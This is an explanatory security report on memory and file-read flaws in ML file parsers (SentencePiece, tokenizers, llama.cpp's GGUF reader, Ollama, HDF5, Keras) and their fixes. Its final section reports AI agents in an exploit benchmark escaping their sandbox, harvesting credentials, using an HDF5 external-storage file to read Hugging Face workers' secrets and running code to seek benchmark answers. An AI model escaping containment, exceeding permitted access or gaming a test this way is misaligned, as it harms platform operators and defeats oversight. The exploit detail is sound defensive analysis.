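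The Python community's advisory database took much longer, listing the flaw on July 7, 2026, almost 11 months after the fix, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1909* (2026). For OpenCV's copy of libwebp, the Python database was prompt but GitHub's reviewed advisory was 11 months late. A team that checks only one of these databases can therefore miss a flaw for most of a year.

Red Hat fixed the flaw in four training containers for its OpenShift AI platform on March 4, 2026, six weeks after the CVE appeared. All four used Python 3.11 and PyTorch 2.4 or 2.5. Red Hat lists its newer containers with PyTorch 2.8 as unaffected, probably because it built them with a later version of SentencePiece. In mid-July, the CVE record still listed two of Red Hat's vLLM containers as affected, with no fixed version.

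Google rated the flaw's severity 8.5 out of 10 and classified it as a local attack that requires some action by the user. That action can be loading a model downloaded from a public hub.

### When Transformers uses the C++ library

Most fine-tuning scripts load the tokenizer through Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running and training models. Transformers can use SentencePiece or Hugging Face's own Rust library, `tokenizers`, depending mostly on which files the publisher supplied.

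If the download contains `tokenizer.json`, Transformers normally passes that file to the Rust library without opening `tokenizer.model`. If the download contains only `tokenizer.model`, Transformers converts that file for the Rust library.

Version 4 of Transformers first loaded `tokenizer.model` with SentencePiece, then copied the vocabulary into a Rust tokenizer. SentencePiece's C++ code therefore read the publisher's file even though the Rust library did all the later work. Setting `use_fast=False` made the job use SentencePiece throughout. Version 5 made the Rust library the main backend for most models and kept a separate SentencePiece backend for others.

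A team can check whether its job uses the SentencePiece C++ library by uninstalling the `sentencepiece` package and loading the model again. If Transformers then raises an error about the missing package, the job was using the library.

The conversion also copies the compiled normalization rules. Docs.rs' *Crate spm_precompiled* describes a Rust package, written for use with `tokenizers`, that reads SentencePiece's binary format directly. An attacker's offset can therefore still reach the Rust code, where it would normally fail a bounds check and cause an error.

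Some software loads `.model` files without going through Transformers. Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's framework for large training runs, has an option to load them directly with SentencePiece. llama.cpp's converter uses `tokenizer.model` for several model families even when `tokenizer.json` is present. A malicious `.model` file could therefore go unopened for a whole fine-tuning run and first be parsed by SentencePiece's C++ code on the machine that converts the fine-tuned model.

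Many adapted models use the original model's tokenizer file unchanged. A team can compare the file's hash with that of the original publisher's copy, or use that copy instead. Neither option works if someone has added pieces to the vocabulary.

Transformers once required all users to install SentencePiece. Lightrun's *sentencepiece==0.1.92 causing segmentation fault*, a copy of a GitHub issue, describes programs that began crashing in PyTorch functions after a routine SentencePiece update, with no malicious file involved. Reverting to the previous version fixed the crashes. In November 2020 a Transformers developer replied that the project would drop the requirement and rely on `tokenizers` instead.

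### A malformed tokenizer.json in Rust

The Rust library also has bugs. OSV's *CVE-2026-85670* (2026) describes one in the code that loads a vocabulary for byte-pair encoding, which joins single characters or bytes into longer pieces. The `tokenizer.json` file contains the vocabulary and a list of merges, such as joining `t` and `e` into `te`.

The library reserves a temporary buffer as long as the longest piece in the vocabulary, then writes the result of each merge into it. In a valid file, every result is in the vocabulary, so it always fits. But if the longest piece has 10 bytes and an attacker adds a merge of two 8-byte pieces, the 16-byte result is too long for the buffer.

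In C++, the same mistake would probably have written six bytes past the end of the buffer. Rust checks the length before writing and stops with a panic, an error that the program isn't expected to recover from. In the MagicYUV flaw, FFmpeg also used one calculation to reserve memory and another to fill it, but this bug lets an attacker cause only a crash.

The severity score of 7.1 reflects no loss of confidentiality or integrity. A training job that loads such a file fails at startup, before it has used much GPU time. A hosted service that loads customers' models faces a greater risk, because a panic could end a process that several customers share. In Python, a panic usually appears as a special exception that `except Exception` doesn't catch, so the service's normal error handling may not help.

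OSV's record also lists a second bug in the same place. If a file defines a prefix for pieces in the middle of a word, and a merge uses a piece shorter than that prefix, a subtraction goes below zero. The record gives the effect as "potential memory corruption in release", meaning the optimized builds that users install. The number does wrap around in those builds, but memory corruption is doubtful because ordinary Rust code still checks the wrapped number before using it as an index. Corruption would require `unsafe` code, and the record doesn't identify any.

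Two days after publication, the record listed every version up to 0.23.2 as affected and gave no fixed version. Even unpatched, the Rust library `tokenizers` is much safer than SentencePiece versions before 0.2.1 for loading a vocabulary from an untrusted source.

Docs.rs' *sentencepiece-rs 0.2.2* describes an independent Rust replacement for SentencePiece that loads `.model` files and splits text without the C++ library. The Rust version has far fewer users than SentencePiece, so a team would need to confirm that both produce the same token IDs before training with it.

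### Text that overflows a buffer

CVE-2025-52566, a flaw in llama.cpp, involves text instead of a tokenizer file. llama.cpp has its own C++ tokenizer and takes the vocabulary from a GGUF file. *CVE-2025-52566* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, attributes the flaw to a comparison of signed and unsigned integers. The developers fixed it in build b5721.

A program that calls this tokenizer supplies a buffer for the results and specifies how many tokens it can hold. llama.cpp splits the text into tokens and copies them into the buffer if their number is within that limit. C++ stores the number as an unsigned integer, but llama.cpp converted it to a signed 32-bit integer for the comparison. A count of 2,147,483,648 would therefore wrap round to a negative number and pass, much as the oversized sum passed Pillow's check. llama.cpp would then copy more than two billion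 tokens into a buffer that might hold a few thousand.

Triggering this flaw requires about two gigabytes of text in a single call, because a tokenizer rarely produces more than one token per byte. Ordinary English averages roughly four bytes per token, so it would take more than eight gigabytes. Each token number takes four bytes, so llama.cpp would try to write about 8.6 gigabytes when copying them. INCIBE lists a score of 8.6 out of 10 for the flaw, but a crash seems much more likely than code execution.

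No large training pipeline is known to tokenize its corpus with llama.cpp. Pipelines normally use `tokenizers`, SentencePiece or OpenAI's tiktoken, whose core is also in Rust. INCIBE describes llama.cpp in its record as software for inference, which means running finished models.

Two llama.cpp programs are small exceptions. An example program for fine-tuning tokenizes a text file with the same code. A second program measures which weights matter most, usually before a model is compressed for export, and it tokenizes a sample text the same way. Both programs tokenize the whole file at once, so splitting the text into short documents doesn't reduce the size of the call. But sample texts are usually far below a gigabyte, and nobody has published a test of the overflow with either program.

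Documents can also reach llama.cpp during filtering if a team uses it to run the model that scores them. Web pages are normally much too short to trigger the flaw. But a script that shortens documents by counting tokens has to tokenize the full text first, so it is safer to limit their size in bytes before that step.

### Bugs in SentencePiece's handling of text

Flaws in SentencePiece's text handling are more relevant than the one in llama.cpp because SentencePiece does tokenize training corpora. *osv-2026-646* (2026), a record copied by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), describes an out-of-bounds read that Google's OSS-Fuzz project found. SentencePiece read eight bytes beyond a heap buffer while searching for the best unigram split of a text.

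It is unclear from the record, dated April 29, 2026, whether unusual text alone can cause this or whether the tokenizer file must also be malformed. If text is enough, a web page could trigger the bug in a job that uses a valid tokenizer file. The harm is probably small, since an eight-byte read would at most crash the job or change how it splits one document. The developers have fixed the bug, but the record lists only source code revisions, so it is unclear whether version 0.2.1 contained the bug. In June, Release Alert still listed the August 2025 release as the latest. Kudo released version 0.2.3 on November 5, long after the fix.

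A common way to speed up tokenization, passing raw bytes to SentencePiece instead of Python strings, can also let malformed text reach its C++ library. Kudo recommends this method, which made encoding about 1.14 times as fast in a test on 30 megabytes of Japanese. Python normally checks that a text file is valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding, when it reads the file as a string. Passing raw bytes skips both the conversion and the check, so malformed sequences in a scraped document go straight to the C++ code. If the job uses several threads, as Kudo suggests for large datasets, a crash on one document stops the whole batch. A team can keep most of the speed by checking the encoding once, when it first stores the text, and passing raw bytes after that.

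## Flaws in GGUF model-file parsers, 2024 to 2026

A GGUF file holds a model's weights, settings and tokenizer vocabulary. llama.cpp reads all three with C and C++ code. Since January 2024, researchers have reported more than ten memory errors in that code, most of them caused by the parser miscalculating sizes.

### What a GGUF file contains

ggml, the library of array operations underneath llama.cpp, publishes the format's specification. A file has four parts, which the parser reads in order. (A tensor is an array of numbers, such as the weights of one layer.)

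| Part | Contents | Numbers the parser relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Header | The letters `GGUF` and the format's version | How many metadata entries and tensors follow |
| Metadata | Named values, such as the model's architecture and vocabulary | The length of each string and array |
| Tensor descriptions | Each tensor's name, shape and number type | The number of dimensions, their sizes and where the data begins |
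| Tensor data | The weights | None of its own |

Each metadata entry is a key-value pair, such as `llama.context_length` and 4,096. The vocabulary is a long array of strings ordered by token ID, and other arrays hold the scores and types that a SentencePiece file would contain. A GGUF file can also include a complete copy of `tokenizer.json`.

A GGUF file names the model's architecture, but the code that runs the architecture is in llama.cpp. ggml's developers have discussed storing the sequence of calculations in the file too, but have so far left it out. The nearest thing to a program in the file is the chat template, which is written in the template language Jinja and formats conversations for the model. The format has no instruction for calling a Python function, whereas a pickle file can make its loader call one.

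A GGUF parser has to reserve memory before it reads each part of a file, and it uses counts in the file to decide how much. A GGUF copy of Meta's Llama 2 7B, for example, has 291 tensors and 32,000 vocabulary tokens. The file stores these counts in 64-bit fields, so an attacker can set them to any number up to about 18 quintillion.

### The 2024 reports

Neil Archibald, of the data company Databricks, reported the first group of flaws to ggml's developers on January 23, 2024. He found "almost no bounds checking done on the file", and his *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* describes six errors, five of which received CVE numbers (CVE-2024-25664 to 25668). The developers merged fixes on January 29. That day, Francesco Benvenuto of Talos, Cisco's security research group, contacted them about an overlapping set of flaws.

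The flaw in the metadata table shows how most of them worked. The parser kept each key-value pair in a 48-byte record. It multiplied the number of pairs in the header by 48 and reserved that many bytes. A 64-bit integer can't hold 2⁶⁴ (18,446,744,073,709,551,616) or more, so a larger product wraps round. Suppose the header gives the number of pairs as 384,307,168,202,282,326:

384,307,168,202,282,326 × 48 = 18,446,744,073,709,551,648

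18,446,744,073,709,551,648 − 2⁶⁴ = 32

The old parser reserved 32 bytes, too few for even one pair's record, and then started filling in hundreds of quadrillions of records. The file didn't have to contain that many, because the parser read pairs until it reached the end of the file and only then reported an error. An attacker could therefore set the length of the overflow by choosing where the file ended. Archibald's test file had 1,280 pairs.

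The other reports describe the same mistake in different fields, with one exception.

| Number taken from the file | What the parser did with it | CVE number |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata pairs | Multiplied by 48 | CVE-2024-25664 |
| Length of a string | Added 1, for a final zero byte | CVE-2024-25665 |
| Tensors | Multiplied by 88 | CVE-2024-25666 |
| Elements in an array | Multiplied by the element's size | CVE-2024-25667 |
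| Strings in an array | Multiplied by 16 | CVE-2024-25668 |
| Dimensions of a tensor | Filled a list with room for four | CVE-2024-21802 |

The flaw in the last row is a missing bounds check, not an arithmetic error. Talos' *llama.cpp GGUF library info->ne heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024) explains that the parser had room for four dimensions but never checked whether the file specified more.

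GGUF's second version probably made the multiplications dangerous by widening the format's 32-bit counts. The largest 32-bit count multiplied by 48 is only about 206 billion, which fits easily in 64 bits. ggml's developers widened the counts to make room for larger models, although no model has anywhere near the four billion tensors that a 32-bit count allows.

Like the libwebp overflow, some of these flaws have more than one CVE number. Talos' *CVE-2024-21825* covers the string-array flaw that Archibald reported as CVE-2024-25668, and Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in llama.cpp* (2024) lists the metadata-count flaw as CVE-2024-23605.

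Both researchers demonstrated memory corruption in the real parser. Archibald's file made the program stop when its memory allocator detected the corruption. Benvenuto loaded malicious files in llama.cpp's command-line program, and AddressSanitizer caught writes beyond the buffers. Neither published a file that ran code. Archibald considered the overflows "fairly easy to exploit", because the attacker chooses much of what the parser writes and can arrange memory with earlier parts of the same file. But an attacker who supplies a model file receives nothing back from the program that loads it, so ASLR is as much of an obstacle as it is for an attacker who puts a malicious video in a dataset.

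### Three more wrong sizes

In June 2025 the llama.cpp project disclosed an overflow in the code that handles the vocabulary. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025), a malicious vocabulary in a GGUF file could trigger it. The code converted the length of a piece to a signed 32-bit number before comparing it with the buffer, so a piece of more than two gigabytes could appear to fit. (A week or so later the developers fixed a similar comparison in the tokenizer, the one that two gigabytes of ordinary text could defeat.)

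Size calculations failed again in July. By then the parser added up the sizes of all the tensors to reserve a single buffer for them. Each size could be within the limit while the sum passed 2⁶⁴ and wrapped around. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), this could cause an out-of-bounds read or write on the heap. The developers added a check to the sum.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) describes another integer overflow in the same function, which the 2025 fix missed. The parser again reserved too little memory, then copied at least 528 attacker-controlled bytes past the end of the buffer. CISA recorded a public proof of concept when the entry appeared on March 12, 2026, whereas it had marked exploitation as "none" for the Pillow, MagicYUV and SentencePiece flaws.

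Six days later, llama.cpp published *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026), an advisory about how the size of a single tensor is calculated. In its example, the tensor is a stack of square layers, each holding 1,024 by 1,024 four-byte numbers, or about 4 megabytes. The file sets the number of layers at just over four trillion. ggml calculated the size of the first layer, then added the space for the others. The attacker chose the number of layers so that the others would take exactly 2⁶⁴ bytes, which wraps round to zero. ggml therefore calculated a size of 4 megabytes for a tensor that would need about 18 exabytes.

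The parser checked the tensor's number of elements when it should have checked its size in bytes. The number of elements had to fit in a signed 64-bit integer, whose limit is 2⁶³ − 1. The tensor passed with about 2⁶² elements, which take up about 2⁶⁴ bytes at four bytes each.

The advisory lists code execution as possible but demonstrates only the overflow. Its version information is also inconsistent, listing builds before b7437 as affected but b7824 as the fixed build. OSV's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) lists every build before b7824 as vulnerable, which is the safer reading. llama.cpp releases several builds a day, and the dates of neighbouring builds suggest that b7824 came out in late January. Users who updated promptly therefore had the fix about two months before the vulnerability was disclosed.

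### Why the same error returned

Each fix corrected the reported calculation but left similar ones elsewhere unchanged. llama.cpp calculates each tensor's size in one function, adds up the sizes in another, and then calculates the memory needed for the whole model. Any of these calculations can overflow and wrap around, and checking one doesn't protect the next. The March advisory recommends arithmetic that reports an overflow instead of wrapping, which would work wherever the developers used it.

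The current C++ reader has a more general defence. In a copy of its code stored on Hugging Face in April 2026, the reader tracks how many bytes remain in the file and rejects any read that would exceed them. It also rejects any array with more than about a billion elements. The byte check would have stopped the 2024 metadata attack early, because a file can't contain 384 quadrillion pairs. It works less well for tensors, because a size that has already wrapped round to 4 megabytes is plausible for a 5-megabyte file.

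A small team of volunteers maintains llama.cpp, which has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, describe ten flaws in the program that they began reporting in July 2025 for the security company Cyera. The maintainers closed several of the reports without a fix, and five flaws were still open on June 1, 2026. Most of the ten affect llama.cpp's server and its Android code, but one of the open flaws is another unchecked multiplication, this time of a number that comes from the calling program rather than the model file.

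The maintainers have fixed the memory errors they acknowledged in the parser. Builds b8146 and later include fixes for all the parser flaws in this table.

| Flaw | Published | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and lengths (CVE-2024-25664 to 25668) | Early 2024 | January 29, 2024 |
| Vocabulary text (CVE-2025-49847) | June 2025 | b5662 |
| Sum of tensor sizes (CVE-2025-53630) | July 2025 | July 2025 |
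| Overlooked overflow in the same function (CVE-2026-27940) | March 12, 2026 | b8146 |
| Size of one tensor (CVE-2026-33298) | March 18, 2026 | b7824 |

The 2026 fixes are more than 300 builds apart, so a version can easily have only one of them. Debian's package of build 8064, for example, has the tensor size fix but lacks the one for the overflow in CVE-2026-27940, unless Debian added it separately. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) still listed the packages for its 26.04 and 26.10 releases as needing evaluation in spring 2026.

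Hugging Face also hosts an anonymous repository, *Security PoC*, containing test files whose names suggest a way to bypass the fix to the tensor calculation. The repository's owner reported the issue privately, and nobody has publicly confirmed the bypass.

### The advisory of May 2026

On May 15, 2026, an advisory on six more GGUF flaws appeared on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source software. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) credits the discovery to Hermes Agent, an AI agent from the company Nous Research, and gives the same date for discovery and publication. Four of the flaws are only in the C++ reader, one is only in the Python reader, and one is in both.

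The highest-rated finding, at 9.1 out of 10, affects both readers. GGUF pads the space between tensors, rounding each tensor's starting position up to a multiple of an alignment value, which is normally 32 but can be changed by the file. The code checks that this value is a power of two but sets no upper limit. According to the advisory, a huge value makes the rounding overflow and leads to an out-of-bounds read.

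This is doubtful on an ordinary 64-bit machine. If the reader is at byte 100 and the file sets the alignment to 2,147,483,648 bytes, the rounding formula correctly gives 2,147,483,648 as the next position. The reader then moves there, two gigabytes in, though the file may be only a few hundred bytes long. Because this is a file position and not a memory address, a read there should fail.

The advisory's sample file doesn't support the claim either. It lists the length of the 17-character key `general.alignment` as 16 and labels the value as a floating-point number instead of an integer. A parser that follows the specification would reject the file before reaching the padding, so whoever prepared the advisory apparently never loaded the file.

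The remaining C++ findings are generous limits and missing checks that might cause a crash. They may be worth fixing, but the advisory doesn't show that any of them corrupts memory.

The maintainers have made no known public reply. Their rules would have allowed them to close the report without reading it. llama.cpp's *Security Policy*, in its early 2026 version, calls for private reports, a working demonstration and at least 90 days to prepare a fix, and it bars reports "written exclusively by AI". Flaws in both the C++ and Python readers count as vulnerabilities under the policy, although the maintainers had narrowed its scope in January. The policy also calls for users to run untrusted models only in an isolated environment.

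### The Python reader

llama.cpp's developers also publish a Python package called `gguf`, which reads and writes the same files with the help of NumPy. The same malformed number has milder effects there, because an index outside a NumPy array normally causes an error and not a stray write.

However, the package has fewer checks than the C++ reader. For example, the Python code covered in the May advisory lacks the C++ reader's limit of four dimensions per tensor. Openwall estimates that a file with a dimension count of 4.3 billion would make Python try to read about 32 gigabytes. NumPy normally truncates such a read at the end of the file, so the real effect is probably smaller.

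An anonymous tester on Hugging Face reported a stronger case. Version 0.19.0 of the package reads an array's length from the file and, without checking it, repeats a loop that many times. A 49-byte test file made the reader loop indefinitely while its memory use grew by about 230 megabytes a second, which would exhaust a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory in roughly five minutes. A version of the file with the correct length loaded in a hundredth of a second. The C++ reader already has the check that would prevent this.

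The C++ reader can exhaust memory too, but it fails faster. In a separate test on Hugging Face, a 13-kilobyte GGUF file with randomly altered bytes caused llama.cpp to request about two terabytes of memory. llama.cpp detected that the allocation had failed and stopped at once.

A crash of this sort can receive an alarming severity score. OSV's September entry, *CVE-2026-52131* (2026), describes a file that trips one of the C++ reader's internal checks, which normally just ends the program without exposing its data. The entry's score of 7.5, however, is for a flaw that exposes all of the program's data without interrupting it. The entry covers build b5693, from June 2025, and earlier builds.

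### Where GGUF enters training

Most fine-tuning doesn't use GGUF. ggml's specification describes it as a format for running models, which people develop in PyTorch or another framework and then convert to GGUF. GGUF files on public hubs usually contain quantized weights, which use perhaps 4 bits per number instead of 16. Quantization discards precision, so people who want to train a model further normally download its safetensors files.

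Training jobs can start from a GGUF file if necessary. Transformers can load one, dequantize its weights and pass them to PyTorch for training. It reads the file with the Python `gguf` package, not llama.cpp's C++ parser. A malicious base model could therefore hang the job or exhaust its memory, but it couldn't trigger the overflows in the C++ parser. llama.cpp's example fine-tuning program does use the C++ parser.

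GGUF appears most often during export. A Python script from llama.cpp first converts the trained model to a large GGUF file. A C++ program, `llama-quantize`, then reads that file and writes a smaller one, with a command like the one in Mintlify's *GGUF format*. Unsloth, a popular fine-tuning library, runs these steps for its users, who may not notice that llama.cpp is involved. The team often loads the result in llama.cpp again to measure how much quantization reduced the model's quality.

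| Task | Reader | Usual author of the file |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a GGUF model in Transformers | Python | The model's publisher |
| Fine-tuning with llama.cpp's example program | C++ | The model's publisher |
| Quantizing a model after conversion | C++ | The training team |
| Evaluating the team's quantized model | C++ | The training team |
| Comparing it with other people's GGUF models | C++ | Their publishers |
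| Scoring training data with a downloaded GGUF model | C++ | The model's publisher |

### Files the team wrote itself

A GGUF file that a team converts itself is much safer than one it downloads, even if the original model came from a stranger. The conversion script counts the tensors, measures the loaded arrays and writes those figures into the new file. An attacker who publishes a safetensors model can't make the script write 384 quadrillion metadata pairs or a tensor of 18 exabytes, because the script would have to hold that much data in memory.

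Text passes through the conversion more freely. The script copies the publisher's vocabulary and chat template and records each string's correct length. An overlong vocabulary piece like the one behind CVE-2025-49847 could in principle survive, but it would have to be over two gigabytes long, so someone would probably notice it.

A team loses this protection when it uses files from elsewhere. Some publishers release their models only as GGUF, and people who want a different size quantize that file again. `llama-quantize` can also take an importance matrix, a record of which weights matter most, and llama.cpp has stored these matrices as GGUF files since 2025. Making one takes time, so people share them. A team that converts its own weights could still use the C++ reader to open a stranger's matrix on the same machine.

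No one has reported an attack of this kind on an export machine. But Ollama, another program for running models locally, had a flaw in its own GGUF code that leaked memory when it quantized a tensor with a false size. *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that anyone who could reach an Ollama server could obtain the contents of its memory, and estimates that more than 300,000 servers were vulnerable. *Bleeding Llama* (Suiche, 2026) explains that an attacker could upload a GGUF file that described a tensor as larger than the data the file contained. Ollama would read past the end of its buffer while quantizing the tensor and save the result in the new model, which the attacker could then retrieve. Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1.

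Ollama is mostly written in Go, a memory-safe language, so GGUF's problems aren't confined to llama.cpp or C++. A training team that quantized someone else's GGUF model with a vulnerable version of Ollama and then published the result might have exposed part of its server's memory in the weights. This is an inference, since the researchers attacked servers, not export jobs.

Updating llama.cpp may not update every copy of its parser. Python programs commonly use llama.cpp through llama-cpp-python, a package that compiles or ships its own copy. In March 2024, Willison advised upgrading any installation of llama.cpp or llama-cpp-python more than a month old. The Python reader in the `gguf` package has its own version numbers, so a team that fine-tunes through Transformers and exports through llama.cpp has to keep two GGUF parsers current.

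## The HDF5 file read in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI used an HDF5 data file to obtain secrets from Hugging Face's servers. The file used a feature of the format that lets one file take its contents from another file on the disk of the machine reading it. The C library that read the file behaved as its documentation describes, whereas the overflows in libwebp, Pillow, FFmpeg and llama.cpp came from programming mistakes. Malicious model files could already use the same feature against Keras, a deep-learning library, whose developers needed two attempts to block it.

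### A file whose data lie elsewhere

HDF5 is a binary format for large arrays of numbers. Scientists use it for measurements and simulation results, and Keras can store model weights in it. HDF5's documentation calls each array a dataset, which is confusing on Hugging Face, where a dataset is a collection of files.

The HDF Group, the non-profit that maintains the format and its C library, explains in its user guide that an array consists of a header and the numbers themselves. The header gives the array's name, dimensions, number type and storage layout. Both parts are normally in the same file, but with external storage the header lists other files that hold the numbers, with a name, starting position and size for each. When a program reads the array, the library opens those files and returns their bytes as the array's values.

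Suppose a header describes an array of 1,000 one-byte numbers and specifies that its data is the first 1,000 bytes of a file called `notes.txt`. If that file begins with "Hello", the array begins with 72, 101, 108, 108 and 111, the codes for those letters. The HDF5 file contains the name `notes.txt` but none of its text. When a program opens the array, the library looks for a file of that name on the machine running the program, using that program's permissions.

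This is useful when an instrument has already written terabytes of raw measurements, because an HDF5 file can describe them without copying them. The feature dates from 1998, and the HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* describes it as made for trusted scientific work. But if the HDF5 file comes from a stranger, the stranger has chosen which local file the library opens. The library has a setting for the directory where it looks for external files, but this is meant to help find them, not to confine a malicious file.

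### From an upload to the worker's secrets

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to a technical report by OpenAI, agents in the test escaped their isolated environment through a flaw in Artifactory, JFrog's package server. They then searched Hugging Face for the benchmark's solutions. On July 10, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that those accounts could write to the platform.

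Hugging Face's servers open uploaded datasets to produce previews, so the agents only had to upload a file and wait for a worker to read it. The report gives these times for July 11, in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:12 | An agent builds an HDF5 file that refers to the worker's environment variables |
| 04:35 | An agent uploads the file |
| 04:38 | A production worker opens the file and returns the variables |
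| 05:04 | Agents share the credentials they have found |
| 15:04 | A different HDF5 file makes a worker return part of its heap |
| 16:07 | A template injection runs the first command on a worker |

Environment variables are settings that a process receives when it starts, and many services use them to hold passwords and access keys. Linux presents them to the process as a file, so HDF5's external storage can read them like any other local file. Hugging Face Datasets turns each HDF5 array into a column, and the preview service returns the first rows of a dataset to anyone who requests them. The worker's secrets would therefore have looked like an ordinary column of numbers.

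Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, lists the names the agents gave to parts of the dataset. All end in `u8`, a common abbreviation for an unsigned 8-bit integer, which suggests the agents stored each byte as one number, as in the `notes.txt` example. Two of the parts returned the worker's source code, which may have helped the agents find the flaw they used next.

An attacker who writes a malicious training file normally gets nothing back from the job that opens it. But a preview service shows people what a file contains, and this one responded within three minutes of the upload. The agents also didn't need any memory addresses, so ASLR didn't stop them.

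The template injection, which made text in a dataset's configuration run as code, came eleven and a half hours after the file read. The agents then ran code on 41 workers. From there they obtained root access to at least one server, administrator-level access to a cluster of servers, and access to four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seem to contain benchmark challenges and solutions.

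### The first disclosure

Hugging Face changed its public account of how the intrusion began. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to two ways of running code: a "remote-code dataset loader" and a template injection. It didn't mention HDF5 or a file read.

Eleven days later, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), still includes the template injection but gives the first step as an HDF5 read that returned local files. The later version is more reliable because it draws on about 17,600 recovered actions, and OpenAI's report also says that the agent ran no operating-system commands during the file read.

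The difference affects how other teams would respond. "Remote-code dataset loader" sounds like the loading scripts that dataset authors could once supply, so a team might conclude that turning those off was enough. But Hugging Face Datasets had already removed loading scripts, the most obvious way to run code from a dataset, in version 4.0, a year before the intrusion. The next feature release, 4.1, added HDF5 support, which let users load an HDF5 dataset with one line of code, and a later release added streaming. The agents' first step came through this newer route.

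Developers who add support for a file format usually accept its library's default behavior. A developer who wants to turn arrays into columns can easily add HDF5 support without knowing about its external storage feature, since few machine-learning datasets use that feature.

### Why the address check failed

The agents had first tried to make a worker fetch an internal address from which cloud servers obtain temporary credentials. The Datasets library blocked this because it accepts only addresses on an allow-list, and Hatagale reports that the error message was "not an hf path". Elastic, a security company, also reports that the agents turned to local files after the allow-list blocked their remote requests.

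The malicious HDF5 file was in a Hugging Face repository, so its address passed the address check. The reference to the worker's environment was in the file's header, which only the HDF5 library would read, after the check had finished. The library then opened a local path, which involves no web address. A firewall on outgoing connections wouldn't have helped either, because the secrets left through the normal preview service.

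noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* places the local path in the dataset's configuration. OpenAI's report describes an HDF5 file built to point at the worker's environment, which fits the way external storage works. A team that only searched configuration files for suspicious paths would probably have missed it.

A useful check has to examine the contents of the HDF5 file. The HDF Group recommends that programs inspect external references without following them. A program can do this because the references are listed in the header, which it can read before requesting any data. Reading the header still passes untrusted bytes to a C parser, so the inspection should run in an isolated process.

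### A memory error on the same day

At 15:04 the agents confirmed a second HDF5 technique, which OpenAI's report describes as a heap over-read. A crafted file made a production worker read past the end of a buffer and return a limited amount of neighbouring memory. OpenAI doesn't give a CVE number or name the faulty function, but the error was probably in the HDF5 library or in native code around it.

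An out-of-bounds read worked against a live service that opens strangers' datasets. The tests of the Pillow, MagicYUV and SentencePiece flaws don't show that those flaws work against such a service. It is unclear what the agents gained from the read. By then they had held production credentials for ten hours, and they ran their first command through the template injection instead.

The over-read complicates the HDF Group's defence of its library. Heber (2026), the group's executive director, writes that external storage behaved as documented, that HDF5 ran no code from the attacker and that Hugging Face fixed the problem in its own software. He accepts that "working as designed" doesn't settle the matter. His account fits the file read, which a library update would not have prevented. But an over-read is a bug, and if it was in the HDF5 library, the library needs a fix.

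The HDF Group's *Release of HDF5 2.1.0 (Newsletter #209)* announces fixes for several other security flaws in HDF5's C code, including one in a decompression routine and one in a function that copies memory. A team that blocks external storage still has to update the library.

### The same feature in Keras

Five months before the intrusion, Google had published a CVE entry for the use of external storage in Keras model files. Lutra Security's *Arbitrary File Read in Keras via HDF5 External Datasets* (2026) credits Giuseppe Massaro with the discovery and gives the vulnerability a severity score of 7.1 out of 10.

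The attacker publishes a model whose weights file refers to a path on the victim's disk. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-1669* (2026), Keras follows the reference while loading the weights, and the bytes from that path become part of the model. Someone who can query the model, or who obtains a copy saved after loading, may then be able to recover those bytes. Keras has a safe mode for untrusted models, but it covers only rebuilding Python objects, not reading weights.

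A fine-tuning team could leak a secret this way by loading a malicious base model, training it and publishing the result. Training would change most of the weights, but any layers the team froze would keep their original bytes. Nobody has reported such a leak. It might also be easy to spot, because text produces very unusual values when read as weights. For example, the four letters `secr`, read as a 32-bit floating-point number, give a value above 10³⁰, while the weights of a working model are mostly smaller than 1.

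Keras's first fix was incomplete. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-12480* explains that Keras still didn't check for virtual datasets, which are HDF5 arrays assembled from parts of other HDF5 files. This second flaw is narrower because it only exposes files in HDF5 format. It can't expose environment variables, but it could expose a private model or research data. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12480* (2026) dates the entry for this flaw to July 1, ten days before the agents read Hugging Face's secrets.

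The exact range of affected Keras versions is unclear for both flaws. For the first, GCVE's *Arbitrary File Read in Keras via HDF5 External Datasets* (2026) includes version 3.13.1, but Lutra Security's range stops just before it. For the second, Rapid7 lists everything up to 3.13.2 as vulnerable and 3.12.2 and 3.14.1 as the fixed releases, without giving the status of 3.14.0. Installing 3.14.1 or later avoids both uncertainties.

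In February, CISA marked exploitation of the first flaw as "none", but that assessment applied only to Keras. A scanner looking for vulnerable copies of Keras would not have flagged Hugging Face's dataset workers. The libwebp overflow caused a similar problem when its CVE entry named only Chrome, but one library update fixed the underlying error. With HDF5, developers have to decide whether to allow external storage in each program that opens untrusted files.

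### Would a memory-safe language have helped?

A memory-safe language would probably have stopped the heap over-read, but it would not have prevented the file read. An HDF5 reader written in Rust that supported external storage would find the same path in the header and open the same file, without any out-of-bounds memory access. Fuzzing with a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer would not reveal a problem either, because nothing crashes and no buffer overflows.

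Hugging Face's own Python code had a comparable flaw. Its Datasets library can load a folder of images or recordings with a metadata file that names each one in a `file_name` field. OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026), published on July 24, reports that versions up to 5.0.0 didn't check this field properly. A malicious dataset could use the field to point outside the folder to any file the program could read. If the user then saved the dataset or uploaded it to Hugging Face, that file's contents were included.

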